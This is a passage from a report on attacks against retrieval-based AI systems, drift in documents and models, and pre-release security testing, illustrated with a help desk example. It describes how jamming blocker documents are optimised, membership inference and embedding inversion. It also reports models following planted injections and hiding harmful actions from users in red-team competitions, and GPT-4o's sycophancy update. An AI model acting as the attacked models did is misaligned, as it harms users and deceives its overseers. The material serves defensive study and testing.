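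None of these filters checks whether the person asking is allowed to read the passage. If the retriever searches only documents a customer is already allowed to read, even a fully successful extraction attack gives her nothing new. The help desk would have to keep other customers' e-mails out of her search results, which is harder when the archive mixes personal details with useful advice.

### Testing for one document

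In membership inference, the attacker already has a document and wants to know whether the store contains it. Even a yes or no can be sensitive, for instance if the document is a patient's letter and the store belongs to a clinic for a particular illness.

Tran and colleagues describe one method in which the attacker blanks out words in the document and asks the system to fill them in. If the store contains the document, the retriever will probably find it and the model can copy the missing words. The attacker needs only to ask questions and see the answers. The survey reports that the attack becomes significantly stronger if the attacker can also see log-likelihoods, which show the probability the model assigned to each word. An ordinary chat window does not display them.

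A model can also fill in blanks from general knowledge, so a high score is weak evidence unless it is compared with the score of a system that lacks the document. Suppose the attacker blanks out ten words in a complaint about a router and the help desk system supplies eight of them. The test is inconclusive if a similar system without the complaint supplies seven, but if that system supplies only two, the complaint is probably in the store. Tran and colleagues describe a method that makes this comparison. Its inventors developed it after finding that similarity between the answer and the document did not reliably show whether the document was in the store. Xu and colleagues list studies that adapt the technique for privacy audits.

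### Rebuilding text from its embedding

Embedding inversion reconstructs an approximation of the original text from its embedding. Mu and colleagues class it as an attack on the retriever. The attacker needs the embeddings, which customers normally never see, and might get them from a stolen backup or a poorly protected database. A company might still guard its index less carefully than its documents because it assumes nobody can learn anything from lists of numbers.

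The attack resembles a guessing game in which the attacker embeds a guess, measures how far it lies from the stolen embedding and changes words to bring it closer. In the two-number example, many unrelated texts could share the returns policy's embedding of (0.6, 0.8). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so far fewer texts would match one.

Text that closely matches an embedding is not necessarily the original wording. DGEA also builds text to fit a chosen embedding, and Qi and colleagues note that the result is not natural language. Its effectiveness dropped sharply when the attacker and the target used different embedding models. For similar reasons, an attacker attempting inversion would probably need the right embedding model, or a close substitute, and some way to favour readable text.

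### A document that stops the answer

Some attackers may want to stop the system from answering. A business owner might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary, or an employee might want to hide complaints. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG*. They plant a single "blocker" document that makes the system decline to answer one question.

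Like PoisonedRAG's black-box texts, the blocker opens with the target question, which put it in the top five more than 97% of the time. The rest is a string of 50 tokens that the attacker finds by trial and error. At each step, the attacker picks one position, tries 32 random replacements and asks the system the target question with each version in place. The attacker keeps the version that produces the answer closest to a chosen refusal, such as a statement that the documents lack the information. The finished string looks like gibberish and contains no instruction.

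The attacker must know the exact question, be able to edit the planted document repeatedly and see the system's answers, but doesn't need to know which models the system uses. The search took 160 steps on average, or about 5,000 test questions for one blocker. That would be difficult against the help desk, because although someone who posts on one of the websites it copies can edit the post, the system copies those pages only once a night. Testing 5,000 versions would take about 14 years.

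Shafran and colleagues drew 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They counted a question as jammed only if the system answered it before the attack but not after. The attack jammed 28% to 73% of the questions, depending on the model, the retriever, the questions and the type of refusal. The system never retrieved a blocker document for any question other than its target.

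Blockers made for the small models transferred poorly, jamming only 0% to 13% of questions on eight larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New blockers that the researchers made against GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash jammed three, one and three questions out of ten, respectively. These results show that such models are not immune, but ten questions are too few to estimate the true rate reliably.

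A simpler blocker just tells the model to ignore the other passages and refuse. It needs no search, and its success rate ranged from under 10% to 90%, depending mostly on the model and the type of refusal. Because it relies on indirect prompt injection, a model trained to ignore planted instructions should resist it. The gibberish version can get past such training. In a test with 20 questions, the training method StruQ mostly weakened the plain instruction but usually made the gibberish more effective, while SecAlign reduced the success rate of both to 20% or less.

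The blockers are easy to detect because they are gibberish. Their average perplexity was 291, against 16 for ordinary documents, so perplexity filters work well here even though they fail on fluent planted text. Rewording the user's question before the search also helped. The retriever still usually found the blocker, but the attack succeeded on at most 16% of the reworded questions. Even without an attack, though, the system failed to answer 5% to 14% of the questions it had answered before they were reworded.

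Training a model to be cautious may make it easier to jam. Among three models of similar size, Shafran and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B, which scored best at avoiding toxic language, was also the easiest to jam. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that a model that readily declines doubtful requests is also easier to manipulate into declining harmless ones.

Users are unlikely to recognise the attack because a refusal, unlike a false return period, contains no claim they can check against the official policy. The company may also mistake the refusal for drift and assume the policy page has gone missing.

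### Where each attack could be stopped

Xu and colleagues classify attacks by whether they violate integrity (here, the correctness of answers), confidentiality or availability. They also match each point of attack in the pipeline with a defence at that point.

| Attack | Access needed | Property harmed | Where it could be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning with false claims | Adding text to the store; roughly knowing the question | Correctness | When documents enter the store; between retrieval and the prompt |
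| Indirect prompt injection | Placing text where the system will read it | Any of the three, depending on the system's powers | When documents enter; in the model; before the system sends data or acts |
| Extraction | Asking many questions and reading the answers | Confidentiality | At the question; at retrieval, through permissions; at the answer |
| Membership inference | A copy of the document; asking questions, ideally with log-likelihoods | Confidentiality | At retrieval, through permissions; at the answer, by withholding log-likelihoods |
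| Embedding inversion | A copy of the embeddings; probably a matching embedding model | Confidentiality | At the index, through access controls and encryption |
| Jamming with an optimised blocker | Adding and repeatedly editing one document; knowing the exact question; seeing the answers | Availability | When documents enter; at the question, by rewording it; between retrieval and the prompt |

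## Drift in the documents, the questions and the models

"Model drift" is a loose name for any decline in a system's answers after release, including declines in which neither model has changed. Four different changes can cause one, and each needs its own repair. They are easiest to separate in the notation already used for poisoning. At time t, the share of questions that the system answers wrongly is

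error(t) = Σ Pₜ(q) · 1[LLMₜ(q, Eₜ(q; Dₜ)) ≠ Aₜ(q)], summed over all questions q.

Time t is measured from release, which is time 0. Pₜ(q) is the share of users who ask question q at time t, and Aₜ(q) is the correct answer at that time. As before, D is the document store, E is the retriever and LLM is the language model. The retriever's embedding model is f.

| What changes | In symbols | Help-desk example |
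|---|---|---|
| The questions | Pₜ ≠ P₀ | Customers ask about a router launched after release |
| The store | Dₜ ≠ D₀ | Staff publish new pages and the nightly copy brings in new forum posts |
| The correct answer | Aₜ(q) ≠ A₀(q) for some q | The company cuts the returns period from 90 days to 30 |
| The models | fₜ ≠ f₀ or LLMₜ ≠ LLM₀ | The supplier replaces the embedding model or updates the language model |

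Machine-learning researchers often call a change in the questions covariate shift and a change in the correct answers concept drift. Either can raise the error rate even if both models are unchanged since testing. Suppose 5% of questions are about returns and the help desk answers them all correctly. The company then cuts the return period to 30 days but doesn't update the policy page. The error rate rises by 5 percentage points, although the models, the document store and the questions haven't changed. In January, when people return Christmas presents and a fifth of questions are about returns, the outdated page adds 20 points.

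### An old policy beside the new one

A company that does publish the new policy may still leave the old page in the store. The two pages have the same heading and nearly the same wording, so their embeddings are almost identical. If the new page scores 0.96 for the customer's question, the old one might score 0.95, and both reach the top five. The language model then has to choose between 30 days and 90 days.

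Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, built a large test of this situation. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and picked out sentences whose facts had changed. A language model turned these changes into 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one. The researchers also built a search engine that held both the current and earlier versions of the articles.

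The search engine ranked documents by the words they shared with the question. Its first five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions, and one with the outdated answer for 88%. A ranking penalty for older documents reduced the outdated share to about 50%, but it also reduced the current share to 70%, presumably because some old pages were still correct. Embedding models had the same difficulty. Of the two tested, the one that found the current passage more often also found the outdated passage more often.

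The researchers then gave language models a fixed set of passages and had another model grade the answers. Each prompt included the current date, the date of each document's last change and an instruction to prefer the latest information. The table compares two sets of five passages. In both, the remaining passages are on topic but do not contain the answer. Where the two percentages total less than 100, the model declined to give a definite answer in the other cases.

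| Language model | One current passage and four without the answer: correct / wrong | One current, one outdated and three without the answer: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% / 5% | 80% / 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% / 5% | 68% / 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76% / 4% | 54% / 21% |

A single outdated passage therefore multiplied the number of wrong answers by three to five, even though the correct passage was also present and the prompt gave the dates. A single planted text in the *PoisonedRAG* experiments did more harm, succeeding on at least 35% of questions. Some difference is to be expected because planted texts, unlike outdated policies, are written to mislead the model, but the two studies also used different models and questions.

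Changing the order of the passages had opposite effects on the two models. Llama 3.1 70B answered 87% of questions correctly with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first, while Qwen 2.5 7B answered 40% and 62%. A developer who chose the best order for one model could therefore get worse answers after switching to another.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that models gave more wrong answers when they received only an outdated passage than when they received neither version. Without a relevant passage, the models tended to reply that they did not know. The help desk would therefore probably be safer with no returns policy among its documents than with an obsolete one.

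These models are from 2024, and newer ones may give more weight to dates. The benchmark's outdated texts were earlier versions of the same articles, whereas outdated text on the open web comes from many sources and varies more. The benchmark is therefore a doubtful guide to web search, but it is more relevant to a company's policy pages, whose old and new versions usually look alike.

Deleting the old page leaves behind the support e-mails in which staff told customers that they had 90 days. It can also remove information the system still needs, because a customer who bought her router before the change may still be entitled to the longer period. A better fix is to record the dates between which each policy applies and have the retriever filter on them. Ranking all older documents lower can't replace this filter, because it would also push down a five-year-old manual for a five-year-old router.

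### Words that are newer than the retriever

An embedding model learns which texts belong together from examples collected before a certain date. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how this fixed knowledge becomes outdated. Familiar words acquire new associations, as "corona" and "vaccine" did in 2020. New words are harder to handle because the model has to fit them among the meanings it already has, and it may place them near something unrelated.

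Suppose the company launches a router called the Finch, and a customer writes that her Finch will not connect. If the embedding model was trained before the launch, its training data probably contained the word only as the name of a bird. The rest of her sentence still indicates a connection problem, so the model retrieves five passages about connection problems, perhaps all of them for other routers. Shah and colleagues report the same pattern for rare names in general. Embedding-based retrievers often match the type of thing a question is about but not the specific one. Retrieval may suffer less if the Finch manual repeats the name often, since the embeddings of the question and the manual would then be wrong in similar ways.

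Keyword search does not have this weakness. The standard method, BM25, counts the words that a question and a passage share and gives rare words more weight, so "Finch" would count heavily from the day the manual enters the store. Many systems therefore combine the two scores:

score = α · (embedding score) + (1 − α) · (keyword score),

after rescaling both to the same range. Shah and colleagues cite research in which α = 0.5 was a good starting point, with lower values for questions that depend on exact terms.

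Their survey gives better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect is. Part of its evidence is that language models become worse at predicting text written after their training. That shows the models' knowledge is out of date, but it doesn't measure how many questions a retriever gets wrong as a result.

### A technical archive that held up

A large change in a document store does not always make the answers worse. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) checked whether ten collections of code and documentation could support the answers to 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. They did this for October 2024 and again for October 2025. In that year, LangChain's own collection shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628.

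The researchers used one language model to break the original answers into 640 key facts and another to judge which documents supported each fact. Documents in the 2025 store supported all but one of the facts, so 202 of the 203 questions still had full support. However, the share of supporting documents that came from LangChain's own collection fell from 51% in 2024 to 25% in 2025, as related projects such as LlamaIndex came to document the same functions.

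Kuissi and colleagues also ranked 14 retrievers on both versions of the store and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs of retrievers that kept their order minus the number that changed order, divided by the total number of pairs, which is 91 for 14 retrievers. When they ranked the retrievers by the share of relevant documents in the top 50, only one pair changed order, so τ = (90 − 1)/91 = 0.978. When they ranked them by the share of key facts covered by the top 20, 14 pairs changed order and τ was 0.692. A company that chose its retriever in 2024 would probably have chosen the same one, or one nearly as good, a year later.

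The ranking of the retrievers was stable, but 12 of the 14 scored lower in 2025, mostly by a little, on a measure that rewards placing varied and relevant documents in the top ten. Used on its own, BM25 fell from 0.228 to 0.187 and came last in both years, so keyword scoring is more useful as a supplement to embeddings than as a replacement for them.

The result may not carry over to a help desk. Open-source projects copy and adapt one another's code, so a function that disappears from one collection often survives in another, but no other company keeps a copy of the help desk's returns policy. The researchers also kept the questions fixed, so the result doesn't reflect any effect of new products or new words in users' questions.

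The third reason is that the test checked whether the 2025 store supported the answer from the original discussion, not whether that answer was still correct. In the notation above, it compared Dₜ with A₀ instead of Aₜ. A help desk that still held its old 90-day policy would pass such a test. Kuissi and colleagues note that on Wikipedia the answer to a question may change, and that a test there might need a new list of key facts for each date.

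### Why new questions do not fit old documents

Changes to the questions, the store and the correct answers usually affect only some topics, but replacing the embedding model can break every search at once. This is because the individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning. Training only has to put related texts close together, and many different arrangements of the same texts can do that.

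In the two-number example, the old model places the question about returns at (0.8, 0.6), the returns policy at (0.6, 0.8) and the page on resetting passwords at (0, 1). Suppose the new model keeps the same arrangement but rotates it by 90 degrees, so that each (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

| | Returns policy | Password page |
|---|---|---|
| Old question, old documents | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| New question, new documents | 0.96 | 0.60 |
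| New question, old documents | 0.28 | 0.80 |

Each model works correctly with the document embeddings it produced. But the new model places the question at (−0.6, 0.8), and the password page scores highest when that is compared with the old embeddings. The system may not report an error, because the old and new embeddings have the same number of dimensions and their inner product can still be computed.

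Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026), in *RELAY*, measured the loss in an image search, where captions serve as questions and images as documents. They embedded the captions with a new model but kept the old model's embeddings of the images. In two of their three upgrades, the correct image came first for only 0.03% and 0.06% of captions, no better than the roughly 0.06% expected from choosing at random. In the third, where the old and new systems were built on the same base model, the figure was 67%, rising to 74% after the researchers re-embedded the images. An operator may therefore see a modest loss after only retraining an existing model, but a search no better than chance after switching to a different one.

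### Re-embed, run both or translate

The usual solution is to embed every document again. The operator builds a second index beside the old one, tests it and then moves the traffic across. The main drawback is the computing time, and estimates of it vary widely. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) puts the time for a million texts at about 100 hours on a graphics processor in one table and at 0.5 to 1 hour in another. Even at the higher estimate, the help desk's 100,000 passages would take about ten hours. Operators with hundreds of millions of documents have more reason to look for an alternative.

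Re-embedding makes the questions and documents compatible, but it does not guarantee better results. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, tested replacement models on a million web passages and found that one supposed upgrade scored slightly below the model it replaced. Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Query Drift Compensation*, trained one model on a series of new subjects and found that it gave poor results on the old subjects, even after they re-embedded the old documents with the updated model. They attribute this to the training, which moved the embeddings of questions and documents by different amounts.

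A second choice is to run both models during the change. If the operator replaces old embeddings gradually within one store, documents with old and new embeddings are ranked together, but their scores may not be on the same scale. In one of the upgrades that Wang and colleagues studied, a method designed to keep the two models' embeddings compatible put the correct image first for 61% of captions before any re-embedding and for 72% at the end. With a tenth of the images re-embedded, the figure was 14%, a drop that tests run only at the start and end would have missed. The newly embedded images scored too high and pushed correct old ones out of first place. Adjusting each group's scores separately brought the figure back to 61%.

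Zhao and colleagues favour another way to use both models. The old index proposes, say, 50 candidates for each question, and the new model embeds those candidates and puts them in order. The system keeps the new embeddings, so the work accumulates as questions arrive. If m questions arrive independently and each draws K′ candidates from a store of N documents, the expected share of the store embedded in this way is at most

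1 − (1 − K′/N)^m.

For the help desk, with K′ = 50 and N = 100,000, the first thousand questions would require at most 39% of the store. The real share would be lower, because popular passages turn up for many questions. In the main experiment the formula gave 29% and the measured share was 25% to 27%. The arrangement makes customers wait longer. Embedding 50 passages took 31 to 187 milliseconds on an otherwise idle graphics processor.

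The third choice is to translate each new question into the old model's arrangement. In the two-number example, turning the question back by 90 degrees repairs the search completely. For real models, the operator embeds a sample of documents with both models and looks for the rotation R that minimises

Σ ‖f₀(d) − R fₜ(d)‖², summed over the sampled documents d.

The system then applies R to every question before searching. Vejendla tested this and two more flexible translations, trained on 20,000 documents from stores of a million. On text, they kept 95% to 99% of the new model's recall and added less than 10 microseconds per question.

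Zhao and colleagues object that the translation should instead be compared with the old model, since an operator who does nothing still has it. In one of their upgrades, the old model placed 83.4% of the relevant passages in the top ten and the new one placed 88.1%. The old model therefore already had 95% of the new one's recall, and a translation that kept 94% would have been worse than no upgrade.

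Their measured results for the same upgrade were far worse than that. These results reflect the quality that users would receive during the re-embedding.

| What the operator does | Relevant passages in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old model until the new index is ready | 83.4% |
| Lets the old index propose 50 candidates and the new model rank them | 87.8% |
| Translates new questions with a rotation | 41.2% |
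| Translates them with the best of five methods | about 56% |
| Has already re-embedded everything | 88.1% |

Translation scored lower than the old model on 14 of 15 pairs of models. On the other pair, two language-model embedders from the same family, it scored higher by less than half a percentage point.

Vejendla found 95% to 99% of the new model's recall, while Zhao and colleagues found 47% to 64% for this upgrade. The test questions probably explain part of this gap, which the choice of comparison does not explain. Vejendla used whole documents as questions and counted the new model's own results as correct, so the translation was both learned from documents and tested on them. Zhao and colleagues used real search questions and passages that people had judged relevant. Vejendla also reports that new questions kept 59% to 72% of the recall without any translation. That is hard to accept,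 because Wang and colleagues found almost none between different models. In addition, the text models Vejendla compared normally produce lists of 384 and 768 numbers, which have no inner product until someone makes them the same length. The less favourable results seem the safer guide for a help desk, whose customers type short questions.

If a supplier withdrew the old embedding model, the help desk could no longer embed questions the old way. That would rule out both keeping the old model and using the candidate method, which needs the old model to search the old index. Even a poor translation might be better than no search while the company re-embeds its store. The company could still train a translation after the withdrawal, because the store already contains the old embeddings and only the new model has to run. With any of these methods, the operator must still embed every document again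 before retiring the old index.

### When the supplier changes the language model

A company that rents its language model has even less control, because the supplier can change the model without altering anything the company stores. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was right 98% of the time in March and 2% in June. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

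Narayanan and Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tested numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They concluded that neither version could do the task. The June version's programs failed largely because it had begun adding formatting marks around its code, which the test treated as part of the program. In their view, the model's behaviour had changed, but the study had not shown a loss of capability.

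Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers. With these included, GPT-4's accuracy was 84% in March and 51% in June, which suggests that the March version was doing more than guessing, at least with the prompts they used. They traced part of the fall to the June version working step by step less often when asked to. This is still a change in behaviour, but a different prompt might recover some of the lost accuracy.

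Those model versions are long out of date, but the distinction between capability and behaviour still matters to an operator. Suppose the help desk's software looks for a page number in square brackets at the end of each answer and turns it into a link. If an updated model puts the number in the middle of a sentence, the links disappear, even though the model is as capable as before. The company then has to repair its software or its prompt, and it could not have predicted the problem from a supplier's benchmark scores.

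A change in manner can also affect the content of answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A help desk running on such a model might be more likely to agree with a customer who writes, "I have 90 days to return this, don't I?"

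Suppliers often let developers request a dated version of a model, which protects them from updates of this kind until the supplier retires that version. A dated version does not protect them from faults in the systems that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September of that year. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour, which came after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

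If a customer's request went to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too, so some people had persistent trouble while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared. A company using the model at the time could have received worse answers without changing its documents, prompt or model name.

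## Security testing before release and what a pass shows

Before release, a company can keep every part of its system unchanged while testing attacks against it, but it can't stop its supplier from changing a model later. The tests give a failure rate for one version of the system. How useful that rate is depends on who attacked, how often they tried and what counted as a failure.

### Testing the help desk step by step

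The testers begin with the earlier table of who can change each input. Each tester plays someone in it, such as a member of staff or a customer, and gets that person's access. A tester playing a customer gets a mailbox and the chat window, but can't see the prompt or the passages the retriever chose.

The company then picks the harms to test and writes down the worst result it would accept for each. It should do this before seeing any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the system achieved.

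| Harm | Test | Limit for release |
|---|---|---|
| A false return period or price | E-mails and web posts state the false figure | 10% of questions, with 20 tries at each |
| A link to an outside website | E-mails contain planted instructions | 1% of tries |
| Another customer's e-mail appears in an answer | A customer asks for it in many ways | No successes, and a separate check of permissions |
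| A refusal to answer an ordinary question | Web posts contain text meant to block the answer | 5% of questions |
| Worse service for honest customers | 500 ordinary questions without an attack | One percentage point fewer correct answers than before the defences |

These limits are invented, and a real company would set them by how serious each harm is. A wrong return period might cost the company one refund, but it can't take back a leaked e-mail. The last row is there because a system that does very little is hard to misuse. Reflection, an AI developer, tested its own and other companies' models and gives an example in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Nemotron 3 Ultra carried out the attacker's goal in only 4.6% of episodes on one set of tasks, but it completed only 22% of the same tasks when nobody was attacking it.

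Next, the testers plant documents in a copy of the store. The copy should be disconnected from outgoing mail and hold all 100,000 passages, because a planted text has to outrank the genuine ones. Testers posing as customers send their texts to a test mailbox instead of pasting them into the prompt, so that each text goes through the same spam filter, splitting and embedding as a real message. The testers also record every planted passage so that they can remove it afterwards and, if an attack fails, see whether the retriever never returned the text or the model ignored it.

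Testers start with fixed attacks because these take little effort to run. They use published collections and any attacks that worked on earlier versions, and they repeat each one several times because the same attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of being missed in one run, but only about a 3% chance of being missed in five.

After that, people and programs attack the system, changing their texts in response to what it does. The company has to decide how many tries they get and how much they can see. Limiting them to a customer's view gives a more realistic success rate, but they find more faults per hour when they can see the prompt and the retrieved passages. A company with time for both tests would probably learn more from the second and report the rate from the first.

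Developers fix what the testers found, and the testers repeat both kinds of attack on the repaired system. Both are needed because the three-layer defence described earlier stopped nearly all of the old attacks but failed against attacks adapted to it. Keeping some questions back until the end also helps prevent developers from tuning their repairs to the test. The company then compares the results with its written limits and either releases the system, repairs it again or removes the feature that failed.

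### What public guidance leaves to the company

Several public documents recommend this kind of work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The 2025 edition classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats indirect prompt injection as a separate class. It is most useful in the first two steps, when testers list attackers and harms. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile covers a wider range of risks and suggests actions for each, including red teaming. It also warns that existing pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to the conditions of use.

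OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, lists the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first. Its entry on weaknesses in embeddings and the databases that store them covers poisoned documents and leaks between users. ATLAS, a catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE, groups attack techniques by stage and includes case studies. Testers can use it to check for attack routes they have missed.

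All four documents are voluntary, and none sets a number of attempts or a success rate above which a company should hold back its product. This is reasonable because a help desk that only writes answers can tolerate more failures than one that issues refunds. But one company can run 50 copied attacks in an afternoon, another can pay skilled people for a month, and both can claim to have followed the guidance.

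In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues that security evaluations have to keep changing, because real adversaries look for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets and defences. It recommends competitions between human attackers as one way to keep up.

### SafeRAG, a fixed set of attacks

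In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) built a test set for retrieval-based systems that shows both the value and the limits of fixed attacks. They collected Chinese news reports from August and September 2024 and had a language model write questions about them, each with at least eight passages that together gave the answer. They checked the results by hand and kept 100 questions. They then made four kinds of planted text, each meant to get past the filters that had stopped cruder attacks.

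| Attack task | Planted text | Help-desk equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Silver noise | Many passages that repeat one part of the answer | E-mails that all mention the need for a receipt and crowd out the deadline |
| Inter-context conflict | A true passage with a small factual change | A copy of the returns policy with 90 days in place of 30 |
| Soft ad | A true passage with a promotion worked into it | Sound advice on Wi-Fi range that also recommends a certain repair firm |
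| White denial of service | A false safety warning that the other passages are distorted | A web post warning that the company's own pages are unreliable |

The researchers tested these texts on four retrievers, two filters and eight language models. Every kind of attack made the answers worse, and even the most obvious one often got past retrievers, filters and advanced models. But the default settings favoured the attacker, because planted texts made up half of what the system retrieved (three of six passages for noise, and one of two for the other tasks).

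Planted text did the most harm when the researchers inserted it after the filter, less when they inserted it after retrieval, and the least when they put it in the store. The retriever never returned about half of the noise planted in the store. A tester who pastes attacks straight into the prompt will therefore overstate the risk from someone who can only write to the store.

The filters show why testers should repeat every test after each repair. One filter shortens the retrieved passages before the model reads them. It removed many of the advertisements and false warnings, but also details that the model needed to give a full answer or settle a conflict between passages. The other filter, which checks whether a passage supports an answer, had almost no effect on the advertisements and warnings. A company that tested only for refusals would adopt the first filter and might not notice that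 its answers had become less complete.

One of SafeRAG's measures also illustrates how a summary score can mislead. Liang and colleagues define retrieval accuracy as

RA = (R_c + 1 − R_a) / 2,

where R_c is the share of correct passages that the system retrieves and R_a is the share of attack passages. A retriever that returns everything scores (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5. So does one that returns nothing, at (0 + 1 − 0)/2. The help desk's testers would need to see both shares.

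Small models scored as safer than GPT-4o and other stronger models, and the researchers suggest that powerful models may be more sensitive to these attacks. The test used 100 questions and models from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about any model on sale now. A published test set also becomes less informative over time because developers can train their models and tune their filters on it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can study it too, and call for regular updates.

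### A fixed attack and an automated attacker

Reflection's language model, Beam, went through both kinds of test before release. In the fixed test, Beam did ordinary office tasks while one of its tools returned text containing a planted message. The message always used the same template and was written as if the user were requesting something harmful, such as forwarding a security code. Beam followed these requests in 3.1% of 949 episodes on one set of tasks and 3.6% of 560 on another. After the developers added a short policy to the model's instructions telling it to treat text from tools as data, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero.

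Reflection notes that a rate of zero means only that nobody observed a success in those episodes. The company also hired Gray Swan, a security firm, to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that learned from many earlier attacks and could try each scenario up to 200 times. The prompt injection tests used 85 recorded agent sessions, with text planted where an outsider could plausibly reach. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most of the areas tested, including prompt injection, Shade eventually found an attack that worked in most scenarios.

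The two tests used different software around the model, so the change in attacker may not explain the whole gap. Gray Swan had also trained the injection attacker against Claude models, which makes comparisons between developers doubtful. Still, a company that ran only the fixed test would have reported 0.3% without knowing how Beam performed against a persistent attacker.

### 464 people and 13 models

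In the public competition mentioned earlier, people made the attacks instead of the program. In late 2025, Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes over three weeks, with support from several developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of their roughly 272,000 attempts succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

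In each scenario, the model had a legitimate task and the participant could insert text in one place, such as a product review or a comment in a program. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model both took the harmful action and kept it out of its final reply to the user. This definition lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions on its reply. The higher figure is more relevant to a company that cares about the action whether or not the user notices.

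The rates also depend on what is counted. The final results cover 37 scenarios, excluding four from a trial round. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all of them. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools such as e-mail (4.8% of attempts) than against agents that wrote code (2.5%), perhaps because the coding scenarios came from real sessions and looked more like the models' safety training.

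The organisers describe their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable a model is in a single turn, since participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked suppliers to switch off any filters around the models, which a deployed product might use. But that description is too strong for the risk of at least one success, because every model's successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. A longer contest would probably have broken more scenarios.

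Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios. Reflection lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, but does not give participants' success rates against each model. Some comparable figures come from a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection that Anthropic used in its tests of Claude Opus 5. According to results quoted on Schneier on Security, the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

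The largest round so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, opened on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026) reported the launch in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, before there were any results. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told him that in the first contest, in 2024, clever attackers usually broke even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, and that models have become substantially more robust since. He also said that fewer people now have both the skill and the will to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge. A lower success rate in a later round could therefore reflect fewer skilled and willing attackers as well as stronger models.

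### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose the help desk's testers send 300 e-mails with planted links, ten for each of 30 questions, and none of them works. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no success in n tries is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence, set the chance equal to 5% and solve:

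(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

With n = 300, p is about 1%, so the help desk barely meets its limit for outside links. If a single e-mail had worked, the measured rate would have been 0.3%, but the highest rate consistent with the test would have been about 1.6%, and under its own rule the company should not have released the system.

Even if each e-mail has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for other clean results.

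| Tries without a success | Highest rate consistent with the result | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 560 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

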